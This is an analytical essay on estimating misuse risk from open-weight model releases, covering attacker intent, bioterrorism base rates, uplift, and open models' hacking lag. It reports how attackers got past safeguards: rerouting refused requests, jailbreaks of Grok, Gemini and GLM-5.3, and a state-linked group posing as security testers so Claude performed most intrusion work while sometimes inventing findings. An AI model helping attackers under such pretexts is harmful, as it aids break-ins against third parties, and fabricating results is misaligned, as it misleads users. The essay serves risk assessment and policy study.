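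The bans did not always last. One operator ran a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. A man producing fake news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts. A French-speaking hacktivist used stolen access keys for a month, which made the activity appear to come from the keys' owners, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work, in which case each provider sees only part of it.

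A provider also loses influence over a project once the project no longer needs its service. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The finished system runs on local models, so banning the consultant stopped the design work but not the surveillance.

Intentions are hardest to infer in biology, where the same experiment can help develop a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic describes five cases of worrying research, including work on adapting bird flu to mammals, but does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. It concludes that software that screens requests cannot reliably identify a user's intent in such fields, and that providers should offer the most advanced biological help only to users they have vetted. Anthropic also thinks users who openly state malicious aims are often unsophisticated.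 Monitoring may therefore work worst against skilled people in biology, where one success could do the most damage.

The report also argues that because criminals, activists and state groups now run similar AI-assisted operations, the main difference between them is "no longer sophistication but intent". If AI is narrowing the differences in capability, tiers that leave out intent lose more information than they used to. But Anthropic is comparing the aims of people who had all decided to attack someone. It also chose its cases because they were notable, so they do not show what share of capable people would make that decision.

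### Whether being watched deters attackers

Monitoring could also reduce the number of people who try. Saxe, writing about a week after the release of GLM-5.2, argues that it had done so until the release. Attackers could open fake accounts with the leading providers and talk the models into helping them, but the providers kept logs, so anyone who discovered the attack later could learn the attacker's methods, goals and targets. Saxe calls this "the cost of hiding in a panopticon" and thinks it limited attackers' use of AI agents during the previous nine months. Saxe argues that GLM-5.2 removed this deterrent because attackers could run it in private and it was the first open model that many developers considered capable of long autonomous tasks.

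If Saxe is right, *q* depends partly on how the developer releases the model, and publishing the weights can raise both *q* and *N*. For 100,000 capable people, an increase in *q* from one in a million to one in 100,000 would raise the chance that someone tries from 9.5% to 63%. An estimate based on how people behave under observation would then be too low for an open release.

Saxe does not say how many attackers held back, though, and many did not. Every account in Anthropic's report belonged to someone who used a monitored service, including groups that Anthropic links to states. Lawfare describes a hacker who used two hosted models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. Researchers learned how he worked from files on a compromised machine he was using to launch attacks, so a private model would not have protected him from that kind of exposure.

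The security company ReliaQuest found that attackers choose between models on capability, reliability and cost as well as control, so some will accept being watched to get a better model. They have less reason to do so as open models improve. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. This was the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, though GLM-5.3 trailed the leading models.

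Cybersecurity Dive reported from the Black Hat security conference that, according to researchers from Accenture and Google Cloud, threat groups are turning to open models to get around the restrictions on closed ones. Avoiding refusals is a different motive from avoiding observation, though the operator of the virologists' platform seems to have had both. The operator sent requests through a service that did not retain data, which hid their content, but sent those that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model.

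Cases of misuse on hosted models show that monitoring does not deter everyone, but they cannot show that it deters nobody, because providers discover misuse on their own services far more easily than anyone discovers it on a private machine. Reports of attackers switching to open models are also inconclusive, because these people were already attacking. Switching makes them harder to stop but does not increase the number of attackers. Saxe's argument depends on people who had the skill and desire to attack but held back for fear of exposure, and providers have no record of such people if they never opened an account.

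## Capable people who do not want to do harm

A capability tier covers everyone with a given ability. A tier of skilled biologists includes vaccine researchers and hospital scientists, and a tier of skilled hackers includes the staff who defend banks and power stations. Almost none of these people will attack anyone, so the first objection to capability-only planning is that the size of a tier is a poor measure of the threat.

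*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, estimates that about 89,000 people (90% range: 23,000 to 405,000) could cause an epidemic by engineering a virus, alone or with very few others, without further help from AI. It puts the chance that at least one of them tries in a given year at about 1% (0.1% to 8%). On the central estimates, a tier containing all 89,000 people would produce roughly one attempt a century.

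This estimate of ability is similar in scale to a better-known warning by the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, who wrote in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would have access to the information they needed to start a pandemic single-handedly. How dangerous that would be depends on how many of them would want to start one.

### Attacks and plots with biological weapons

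Righetti drew on several historical collections. One database lists 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, 263 of them successful. Of the 130 attempts involving biological agents, 26 succeeded, and ten of those were made by individuals rather than groups. Another survey found 14 cases in the twentieth century of terrorists being interested in biological weapons, and in eight of them the terrorists acquired one. The totals differ because the collections cover different periods and define an attempt differently.

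Few of these people wanted to commit mass murder, and those who did chose agents that do not cause epidemics. Righetti therefore asked, for each of the better-documented cases, whether the attacker would plausibly have pursued an epidemic weapon if able to get one. This was true of about two cases among science and engineering graduates. Counted as two in thirty years, they give a rate of roughly 0.01 attempts per million people per year, or one per 100 million. The US homicide rate, 5 to 8 per 100,000 people per year, is at least 5,000 times as high.

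Two cases show that people can have both the ability and the intention to do harm. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, and it wanted to cause mass death. It tried several times to make biological weapons, failed, and turned instead to sarin, which it released on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people. In 2001, someone posted anthrax to American journalists and members of Congress, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had long studied anthrax for the US Army and who died in 2008 before any trial.

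Aum already had violent aims in its early years but was still seeking the means to carry them out, so a capability tier would have underrated the cult at that stage. Ivins, if the FBI was right, had the ability for many years before he used it to kill. A capability tier would have grouped him with every colleague who had the same training and access, none of whom mailed anthrax.

In Righetti's interviews, experts gave some reasons for the low rate. Most terrorists want attention for a cause, which a bomb or an assassination can bring with much less work. An infectious disease could also kill the attacker's own supporters, and al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person. But some doomsday and anti-human ideologies would welcome a pandemic, and people who act alone have fewer allies to protect. Nearly all the experts thought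 the motive exceptionally rare, but several thought an attempt once in a generation plausible.

### Attackers who want money

Hacking is different because it is profitable. A person who would never kill anyone may still steal passwords or lock a company's files for ransom, and can repeat the crime for years. Murray and colleagues cite estimates that cybercrime causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Six of their nine models cover attacks on victims chosen for their money or data, two cover sabotage of infrastructure, and one covers espionage.

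The objection is still true of hackers, since most people with the skill to break into a network are employed to protect one, but it has less effect on the decision. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 million people could carry out a certain kind of fraud with a model's help and that one in a thousand did. Counting everyone in the tier would overstate the number of attackers a thousandfold, but the developer would still have to plan for 10,000 of them. At Righetti's rate of one in 100 million, 10 million capable people would produce an expected 0.1 attempts a year.

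The mistake of treating everyone capable as hostile therefore raises the estimated number of attackers from thousands to millions in one field and makes a rare possibility seem certain in the other. A single set of tiers for both fields hides this difference.

### Whether ability and intention are independent

A developer could correct the tiers by multiplying the number of capable people by the rate of harmful intent in the general population, but only if capable people are as likely as anyone else to want to do harm.

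Righetti assumes that people with doctorates in laboratory biology make 0.3 attempts per million people per year, science and engineering graduates make 0.03, and everyone else makes 0.01. One reason for the difference is that a virologist is more likely than an accountant to think of a virus as a weapon. Another is the prospect of success. Someone who expects a 1% chance of success after a year's work has less reason to start than someone who expects a 20% chance after three months, which is 80 times the chance per month of work.

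A 1% yearly chance that someone in a group of 89,000 people makes an attempt averages out to about 0.11 attempts per million people per year. A developer who applied the least-trained group's rate to all 89,000 would underestimate the number of attempts about elevenfold.

Groups that recruit for skill, as Aum did, can also create a link between skill and violence. The best-known study of this link is *Why Are There So Many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?* (2009), by the sociologists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog. They found that engineers made up more than two-fifths of the violent Islamists whose university subject they could identify, far more than expected from engineers' share of graduates. They considered four explanations: chance spread through friendship networks, recruiters' demand for technical skill, a mindset that suits the ideology, and frustrated careers in countries that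 trained engineers but had no good jobs for them. They favoured a combination of the last two.

Their study does not show that technical skill makes people violent in general. Engineers were almost absent from violent left-wing groups, so the link depends on the movement and perhaps on the labour market. Engineers can also be over-represented in violent groups even if very few of them join. If one graduate in 10 million joined a violent group each year and engineers were four times as likely to join, four engineers in 10 million would join each year.

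Training could also lower the rate of hostility. A doctorate takes years of supervised work, and a scientist who has finished one usually has a career to lose. Laboratories that handle dangerous organisms vet their staff. Nobody has measured how much these factors lower the rate, and the anthrax case suggests that vetting can fail. Still, they are reasons not to assume that expertise always makes hostility more likely.

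Someone who wants to do harm must also persist through months of failed work. Righetti estimates, from past plots and a survey of experts and forecasters, that of those who put in a month of effort, about 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six, 8% for a year and 4% for two years. If AI shortened the work, some of those who now give up would finish, even though the number of people who want to do harm would stay the same.

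### Adversaries who respond to opportunity

In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticised a formula that American officials used to decide which buildings, bridges and power stations to protect from terrorists. Analysts estimated the probability of an attack (threat), the probability that it would succeed (vulnerability) and the damage it would do (consequence), then multiplied the three numbers.

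Cox objected that the numbers depend on one another. Terrorists look for weak targets, so guarding one building lowers the threat to it and may raise the threat to the building next door. An analyst who estimates the threat first and holds it fixed while comparing defences will choose badly. Cox recommended modelling the attacker's decision. The analyst works out the attacker's best response to each of the defender's options, and the defender picks the option with the best outcome for itself after that response.

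The criticism applies to any rate of harmful intention measured before a model's weights are published, because publishing them changes what attackers can do. In Saxe's argument about monitoring, for example, fear of exposure kept the rate down. An easier method could also tempt people who never feared exposure, so the developer would need separate estimates of the rate for closed access and open weights.

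Defenders of capability-only planning can use this against the objection about harmless experts, since a reassuring past rate may not hold after the release. But Cox's remedy gives intentions more weight than the formula did. Planners must work out what attackers want and how they would pursue it under each option, which they cannot do by looking only at capabilities. The remedy is weaker in this setting because it works best for attackers who choose sensibly between methods, and Righetti notes that terrorists are often not very strategic.

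It is also uncertain which way attackers would respond. A model that helps with an unfamiliar weapon probably helps with familiar ones too, and an attacker may prefer those. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, argue that terrorists have historically favoured technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt over sophisticated innovations. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the American think tank CSIS, likewise predicts that extremists will exploit AI opportunistically, with effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". An open model may still be cheap and simple enough to suit such attackers once someone else has removed its safeguards and made it easy to run.

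Groups that are already violent adopt new tools. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reports that the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram has integrated AI into its combat and daily operations. There is weaker evidence that new opportunities create new attackers or new aims. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen during the 2010s, and individuals with no link to a group carried out half of them, so rates can change within a few years. But researchers cited by Righetti found that the COVID-19 pandemic, which showed how much harm a virus can do, did not seem to increase al-Qaeda's or Islamic State's interest in biological weapons.

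### Models that estimate intention separately

Several recent models estimate the number of people who would try to do harm separately, instead of including it in a capability tier. Righetti's model does this most explicitly. It multiplies the number of people in each of three groups by the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share of those who would overcome practical obstacles such as avoiding detection, and the share who would try in a given year. It then multiplies the result by the chance, about 20%, that a released virus causes at least 10,000 deaths.

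The table gives the central inputs for today and for a scenario where AI coaches people through laboratory work and planning. Where two figures appear, the second is for the AI scenario.

| Input | PhDs in laboratory biology | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.05%, then 1% |
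| Of those, would overcome practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 in both | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |

In the AI scenario, the number of capable people rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, while the yearly chance of an epidemic rises sevenfold, from 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) to about 1% (0.15% to about 13%). The chance rises less because most of the newly capable people come from groups that are less likely to try to cause an epidemic. Counting capable people alone would therefore overstate the increase in risk.

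Righetti also changes the bottom row in response to the technology, as Cox would want, doubling the rate for the two less-trained groups in the AI scenario. If those rates had stayed the same, the table would give a rise in expected attempts of a little over fourfold instead of a little over sevenfold. A large part of the forecast increase in risk therefore comes from an assumption about how intentions will react, and there is no direct evidence for that assumption.

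With the same inputs, PhDs are about a fifth of the capable people today but account for about three-quarters of the expected attempts. In the AI scenario, they account for about a fifth of the attempts, and science and engineering graduates account for about three-fifths. The most skilled group is still the most dangerous per person, so a ranking of individuals by capability would be correct in both cases, but it would not show that most of the danger had moved to a lower tier.

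Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, reviewed Righetti's work and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6% in the AI scenario, where the 90% range was 0.1% to 3.3%. A larger survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, had similar results on a somewhat different question. In it, 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

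Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025. The experts underestimated how fast capability would improve, and capability is something evaluators can at least test. They gave a single probability for the whole chain of events, so their answers do not show whether they would have been better at judging how many people would try.

The survey also asked how safeguards would change the risk. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. The estimate fell to 0.4% if DNA suppliers were also legally required to screen customers and orders, and leading models had to stay closed and be protected against users who try to talk them out of refusing. The 0.4% estimate covers all these measures together, so it does not show how much of the reduction comes from keeping weights closed.

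In hacking, Murray and colleagues found that 2025-level AI raised expected damage in seven of their nine scenarios. None of their four factors (attackers, attempts per attacker, success and damage) drove the increase in every case. They also asked an AI model to play five security experts. On one ransomware scenario, its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The resulting increases in total risk could differ more than tenfold. Only nine of the 43 experts they approached took part, and they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

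These models start from a hostile actor. Murray and colleagues define a scenario by its attacker, target and method, and treat intent as following from the attacker and method. For example, a ransomware gang wants money. This is reasonable for comparing attacks, but the harmless majority then enters the calculation only through the estimated number of attackers.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) adds the release decision. For each route to harm, it multiplies a baseline volume of opportunities by the extra volume of attacks that AI makes possible, the chance of success and the harm per success. It then weights each route by how exposed it is under a given form of release and sums the results. The same attack can therefore count for more under open weights than under closed access. The paper's five attacker tiers adapt RAND's to people who use AI against third parties. They range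 from "low-skill, high-volume attackers" to state operators, so the lowest tier describes how often people attack as well as how skilled they are.

Other analysts give their judgements in words rather than numbers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) considers whether more wars without direct fighting between great powers would raise the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as AI spreads. It judges the rate of attempts, the rate of success and the severity of an attack separately. It concludes that an overall increase is "likely or probable", mainly because attempts would succeed more often. It expresses less confidence that there would be more attempts.

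### A benchmark in which the user states a purpose

Most safety tests, including Tech Against Terrorism's pilot benchmark, do not account for how many users intend harm. In 2026 the organisation, which works against terrorist use of the internet, asked 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, for help with terrorism and graded almost 2,500 answers. The requests stated a harmful purpose, stated no purpose, or claimed to come from a researcher. For comparison, the organisation checked what a competent person could find by searching the web.

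About a third of the answers gave meaningful help beyond what a search would provide. Models complied with 17% of requests when the stated purpose was harm and 42% when it was research, with the same technical content. Two open models whose safeguards outsiders had removed complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

The pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse that the organisation had identified. Each test was a single written question with no follow-up, so a persistent user might get more help. Later results were consistent with the pilot's. Three in five models failed the organisation's terrorism safety test, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

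The benchmark measures what happens after a hostile person asks for help. Its designers write the hostile requests, so the results cannot show how many real users would make them. But the effect of claiming to be a researcher is relevant to the objection. Real researchers vastly outnumber terrorists, so a model that refused everyone would be useless to most of the people who ask. A terrorist can exploit the need to serve researchers by making the same claim.

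Tech Against Terrorism also keeps a record of more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths. These cases show that hostile users exist, but calculating a rate would also require a count of everyone who could have used AI in the same way and did not.

### Estimating very rare events

Defenders of the capabilities doctrine reply that a low rate estimated from a handful of cases is no basis for an irreversible decision. The statistics support them, because estimates from so few cases are very uncertain. If two relevant events occurred in thirty years, a standard 95% interval for the expected number runs from about 0.24 to 7.2, so the true frequency could be as low as one event in 124 years or as high as one in about four years. Even this thirtyfold range holds only if the two cases are the right ones, there were no others, and the future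 resembles the past.

Public records may undercount people who intend to do harm, because police do not publicise every plot they stop and would-be attackers who give up may leave no trace. Public sources list about eight incidents involving ricin, a plant poison, in the United States this century, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it, which is over 30 times the rate of listed incidents.

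Other estimates of the rate do not settle the matter, because they differ by a factor of up to five million. Righetti compared epidemic terrorism with better-recorded violence, such as attempts to assassinate American presidents, and arrived at about 0.1 attempts per million people a year. Multiplying the number of people with relevant extreme beliefs by the share of extremists who turn violent gave a lower bound between 0.00002 and 0.01. Surveyed forecasters' estimates for science and engineering graduates ranged from 0.01 to 100, which Righetti treated as an upper bound.

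Righetti expects this part of the model to be harder to improve than the others, although governments with secret intelligence may have better evidence. Trials can measure how many graduates manage a laboratory task with AI's help, but not how many would try to start an epidemic.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes a deeper difficulty, which it calls the Lucretius problem. People infer future risks only from what has already happened, so they give no probability to catastrophes that nobody has imagined. As a remedy, the paper proposes generating catastrophic scenarios systematically and refining them before estimating how likely they are.

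Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) do something similar for terrorism in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center. They imagine that a major attack has taken place with AI's help and ask which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could have contributed to it. They end with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack, whether cyber, biological or chemical, may occur. Such predictions can draw attention to weak points that past cases would not reveal, but they are not estimates of how many capable people would attempt an attack.

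The defenders are right that the rate is very uncertain, but some values are implausible. If one in 10,000 of Righetti's 89,000 capable people tried each year, there would be about nine attempts a year. If each attempt had a 20% chance of taking off, there would be nearly two deliberate epidemics a year, but none has been recorded. That absence rules out a high rate among people who already have the ability, but it doesn't show whether the rate is one in 10 million or one in a billion.

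This limit does not necessarily apply to people who would gain the ability from a published model. Their restraint has never been tested in the same way, and Cox's criticism is a reason to expect their behaviour to change with the opportunity. But most of them are ordinary graduates, and the evidence on other kinds of violence does not suggest that a large share would try to kill at random. A developer has reason to use a wide range of attack rates for them, with a higher upper end than the past alone would suggest, but not to treat them all as attackers.

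Whether that range is too wide to be useful depends on the harm. In Righetti's AI scenario, without further safeguards, it runs from 1,200 to 305,000 expected deaths a year. If publishing a model would by itself cause that scenario, a developer who would refuse to publish at 1,200 expected deaths a year does not need a better estimate of people's intentions. For fraud or ordinary hacking, where a release also has large benefits and no single attack is a catastrophe, the decision is more likely to depend on where in the range the true figure falls.

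## Which attackers gain from published weights, and whether states need them

To estimate how much harm a release would add, a developer needs to know more than the number of hostile people, because some could carry out their plans without the model and others would fail even with it. The developer also needs to estimate uplift, which is how much the model increases an actor's chance of success or the harm it can do. Capability tiers may mislead here, because the strongest attackers need the least help. States are the usual example. If their agencies already have better tools than anything a company would publish, they gain nothing from a release.

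### From theft to release

RAND's tiers indicate which attackers could steal a model's weights, but once a company publishes the weights, attackers in every tier have them. Tse and colleagues point out that a release has "no mechanism to admit some actors and exclude others". They conclude that developers may need to treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

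After a model's weights are published, an attacker's tier still roughly indicates what the attacker could do without the model, but not how much the model would add. An attacker in a high tier may gain little because it already has the skills, or it may gain a lot if only skilled people can get the best results from the model.

Tse and colleagues sort users by what they can do to the model. Ordinary users run it with ready-made software. Skilled developers can adapt it with public tools on a single server, and professional teams can retrain it fully and build larger systems around it. The best-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to a model developer's. But Tse and colleagues think the interaction between these groups matters more than any single group, because skilled users can pass modified versions to unskilled ones.

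This makes the tiers less distinct, because the developer has to consider what a novice could do with the most helpful version anyone might share, and that depends on other people's skills as well as the novice's own.

### Extra successes in three tiers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 hostile novices, 20 hostile specialists and 3 hostile states each attempt the same kind of attack once.

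| Attackers | Success rate without the model | Success rate with it | Expected successes without it | Expected successes with it | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 novices | 0.1% | 1% | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 20 specialists | 20% | 30% | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 states | 90% | 91% | 2.7 | 2.73 | 0.03 |

States rank first and novices last by capability, both before and after the release, but the order reverses when attackers are ranked by how many extra successes the release gives them. A state's success may do far more damage than a novice's, but each one would have to do 300 times as much for the three states to add as much harm as the novices.

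The ranking of tiers by uplift per attacker depends on whether uplift is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. A novice's chance of success rises tenfold and a specialist's by only half, but the novice gains 0.9 percentage points while the specialist gains 10. Novices add the most successes in total only because there are so many hostile novices. If there were 200 instead of 1,000, they would add 1.8 successes, slightly fewer than the specialists.

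Righetti's inputs for epidemic terrorism follow a similar pattern. In the AI scenario, the ability to make a virus increases by a larger proportion for science and engineering graduates, but by more percentage points for PhDs in laboratory biology.

Modified versions of the model could also change the example. Suppose the model's trained refusals held the novices' success rate to 0.2%. The novices would then add one success, half as many as the specialists. If someone shared an altered version that raised the rate to 1%, the novices would add nine successes. Eight of those nine would depend on the skill of whoever altered the model, who might not want to attack anyone.

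The task and the number of attempts also stay constant in the example. A state that already succeeds 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points on that attack, but it could use the model to attempt harder operations or more of them.

### How far open models trail closed ones in hacking

If states set the frontier, published models should be well behind states' best tools. No public test includes secret government tools, but British and American testers have measured how far the leading open models trail the leading closed ones.

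The July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models on 70 tasks, each testing a particular hacking skill. The easiest needed some technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest were typical work for someone with over ten years' experience. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

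AISI also ran the models on simulated networks. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Combining the two kinds of test gives a lag of four to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

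AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. A model may also stall there because it cannot keep track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step. The networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success on them does not mean a model could defeat a well-defended company. But AISI did not tune the open models for its tests and thinks it probably underestimated their abilities slightly.

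The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It put the model's hacking ability close to that of Opus 4.6, and its overall ability close to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Newer closed models were well ahead. On a set of hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2 solved 39%, while GPT-5.5 solved about 70%.

Later in July, the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the best American models. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, whereas the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times.

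The joint assessment also used ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks and gives credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

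Open models have since improved. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, was the best open model on the hacking index of the research group Epoch AI. Closed models had reached the same score six to seven months earlier.

The newest measurement is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026). Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. On three new simulated networks with stronger security, it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, so it lagged by about four months at release and five when its weights came out. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed roughly the same since July, while the hacking ability of openly available models had risen.

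Moonshot had tried to limit the model's hacking ability by cutting hacking data before releasing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The December result suggests that this did not keep the ability far below the frontier, possibly because much of the skill comes from general programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on a test of programming agents, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%.

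The lag also depends on what testers measure. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI found the model about eight months behind in overall capability. AISI, however, put V4-Pro only five months behind on narrow hacking tasks. In May, Epoch AI calculated that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January on its index of general capability. None of these figures can be used as an estimate of the lag in biology, which needs its own tests.

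### The frontier that an attacker can reach

These comparisons understate what a published model offers most attackers. The American closed models in the joint assessment ran without the filters and other system-level safeguards that companies put around the public versions. The Decoder notes that the skills measured this way are nearly impossible to reach through public interfaces. An attacker without special access has to choose between an open model and a closed model that will often refuse to help.

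SaferAI, a safety organisation, tested this difference. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking or biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos summed this up as "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." For a hacker who can't get past Claude's refusals, a model a few months behind may be the best one available.

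Closed models' safeguards also fail. The Next Web reports that Far.ai found hundreds of ways to get Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to answer requests they would otherwise refuse, each of which worked on many kinds of request. The models' developers can fix such weaknesses once they learn of them. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but did not work on protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. The exact percentages matter little for people who run the weights privately, because they can remove the safeguards.

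Which tier gains most may depend on how much of an attack the model can complete. Kimi K3 made progress on many ExploitBench tasks but never took full control of the target. An attacker skilled enough to complete the last step could use that partial work, but a novice could not. According to Fasano and colleagues, GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks by itself, so a novice needs less skill. As open models improve, novices could therefore replace specialists as the tier that gains most, and a developer cannot assume that the next release will benefit the same tier most as the last one did.

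An experiment by Epoch AI shows that some attacks now need little money. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Firefox's maker had published but not yet delivered to users. The model used the fixes to identify the flaws and build working attacks on six recent versions of the browser. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing power (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), which is the budget RAND allows for its lowest tier.

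AISI's costs were lower still. One full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, $1,000 would buy an amateur 11 runs with Opus, 21 with GLM-5.2 or 840 with DeepSeek. In the December tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42 per successful run (Faisal, 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*).

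Low costs do not show that a novice would succeed. Epoch's researchers knew what to ask for and how to check the results. The simulated attacks also start inside the network, whereas a real attacker would first have to get in. The joint assessment concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

More importantly, all these tests measure what a model can do alone. To fill in the success rates in the invented example, researchers would have to compare how novices and specialists do on the same task with and without the model. AISI's difficulty levels are only a partial substitute. If a model can solve a problem that usually takes ten years' experience, it can give a novice a new ability and save an expert time, but the test does not show how well either would use it.

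### Whether rich states have equal or better tools

The claim that states set the frontier combines several ideas that need separate evidence. One is that rich states gain little from any published model because their own tools are at least as good. This is plausible for hacking as a whole, since a leading agency has skilled staff, knowledge of undisclosed flaws in common software, and access to networks that it has built up over years. It is less clear that such agencies have better AI models than the published ones.

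Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used a closed commercial model, through Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

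The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Claude then looked for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and its human operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic eventually noticed the sustained activity and, over the next ten days, banned accounts, warned affected organisations and informed the authorities.

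If Anthropic's attribution is right, at least one state-backed group preferred a foreign company's model to whatever else it had, even though the company could monitor and ban the group. That is evidence against the idea that every state-backed group has equal or better AI of its own, but it does not show what the best-equipped agencies have. The group may have been a contractor without access to its government's best tools, or its managers may have wanted to keep those tools out of an operation that someone might discover.

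Most of the group's other tools were standard, freely available security-testing programs, and its custom software mainly connected them to Claude. The resources that put a leading state at the top of RAND's scale therefore had little visible role in the technical work, though they may have helped the group choose targets and use the stolen information.

The case also suggests that states could gain more than the invented example assumes. The operators succeeded against only a handful of 30 targets, far below 90%. Claude sometimes exaggerated or invented findings, such as passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. A more reliable model might have helped them break into more targets.

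Saving labour could matter even more. If people do only 10% to 20% of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. Suppose each of the three states in the example could run five operations with the staff it now needs for one. They would make 15 attempts at a 91% success rate and expect 13.65 successes, about 11 more than the original 2.7. That increase is larger than the novices' 9, so the ranking by added harm changes again. This assumes that staff time is the only limit and that there are enough worthwhile targets.

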